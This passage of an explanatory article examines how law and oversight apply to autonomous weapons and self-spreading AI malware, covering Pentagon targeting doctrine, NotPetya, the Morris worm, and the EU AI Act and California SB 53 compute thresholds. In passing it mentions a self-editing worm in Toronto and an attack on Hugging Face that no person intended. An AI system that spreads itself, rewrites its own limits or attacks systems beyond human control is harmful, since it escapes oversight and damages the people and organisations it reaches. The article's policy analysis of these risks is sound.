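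The government has a good reason for this rule, since a supplier, or someone who hacked the supplier, could otherwise switch off an army's systems during a battle. But the rule also removes a way to stop the systems that does not depend on their owner. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit because so little law deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and it would allow the strike on the square.

A Pentagon official said that its AI systems "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon used any frontier model in autonomous weapons. The dispute is therefore mainly about future systems. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates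 systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as having a human on the loop rather than in it.

Trump's memorandum also ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days, by about 3 September. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the "compressed" schedule. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version by late November. A Senate committee has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons, but Congress may not pass them.

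### Worms and the law

The rules for autonomous weapons hardly cover malware. The Pentagon's directive excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", and the Geneva talks concern conventional weapons. The directive would therefore require senior review for an armed drone that chose its own targets, but not for an American military worm that did the same.

No treaty specifically bans self-spreading malware, but in an armed conflict the law of war forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit to military targets. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 study by international lawyers, applies this rule to cyber operations. Spreading alone would not necessarily break the rule. Stuxnet, for example, spread far beyond Natanz but sabotaged only a particular configuration of equipment. Malware that encrypts every computer it reaches would be much harder to justify. If a worm edits its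 own code, as the one in Toronto did, a lawyer who reviews it before release also can't know which limits later copies will keep.

Governments have condemned the uncontrolled spread of malware when a rival was responsible. In 2017, NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and destroyed their data. The White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Russia denied responsibility. The UN's 2015 norms for peacetime include not damaging other states' critical infrastructure, but they are voluntary.

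Criminal law is stricter with individuals. In 1988, Robert Morris, an American student, released a worm that spread much faster than he had expected. A US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter other people's computers without permission, but not that he meant to cause damage. Someone who loses control of a worm can therefore still be guilty of releasing it. This reasoning is hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which no person intended.

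Rules for AI developers mostly cover the largest models. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, even if the models are open-weight. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of a model's training calculations is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it was trained on. For a model with 8 billion parameters and an assumed 15 trillion tokens:

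6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about a fourteenth of the EU threshold, but a model of that size is already large for malware to carry. California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A worm that closed a few hundred dental clinics would probably do less harm than that.

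### What anyone can check

Investigators can check some limits without the army's help. They can map where and when drones struck to find attacks outside the permitted area. But to check whether an operator had twelve seconds per target or one, they need the army to keep records of human approval and share them.

Even the US review process is mostly hidden. After the 2023 update, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore can't tell whether officials approved a weapon, exempted it or waived the review.

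In October 2026, Congress's auditors reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but supervision is unlikely to be better documented in countries with neither the Pentagon's money nor outside auditors.

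More than sixty UN members, including Iran and North Korea, are not parties to the convention, so a new protocol would not bind them. Armed groups have duties under the law of war when they take part in a conflict, and criminals are subject to criminal law, but neither will submit a weapon for review. Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit such weapons.

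A ban could still make these weapons harder to get, because many drones and much of their software come from companies that governments can regulate. It would do less to limit malware. Governments can impose conditions on new open-weight models before release, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
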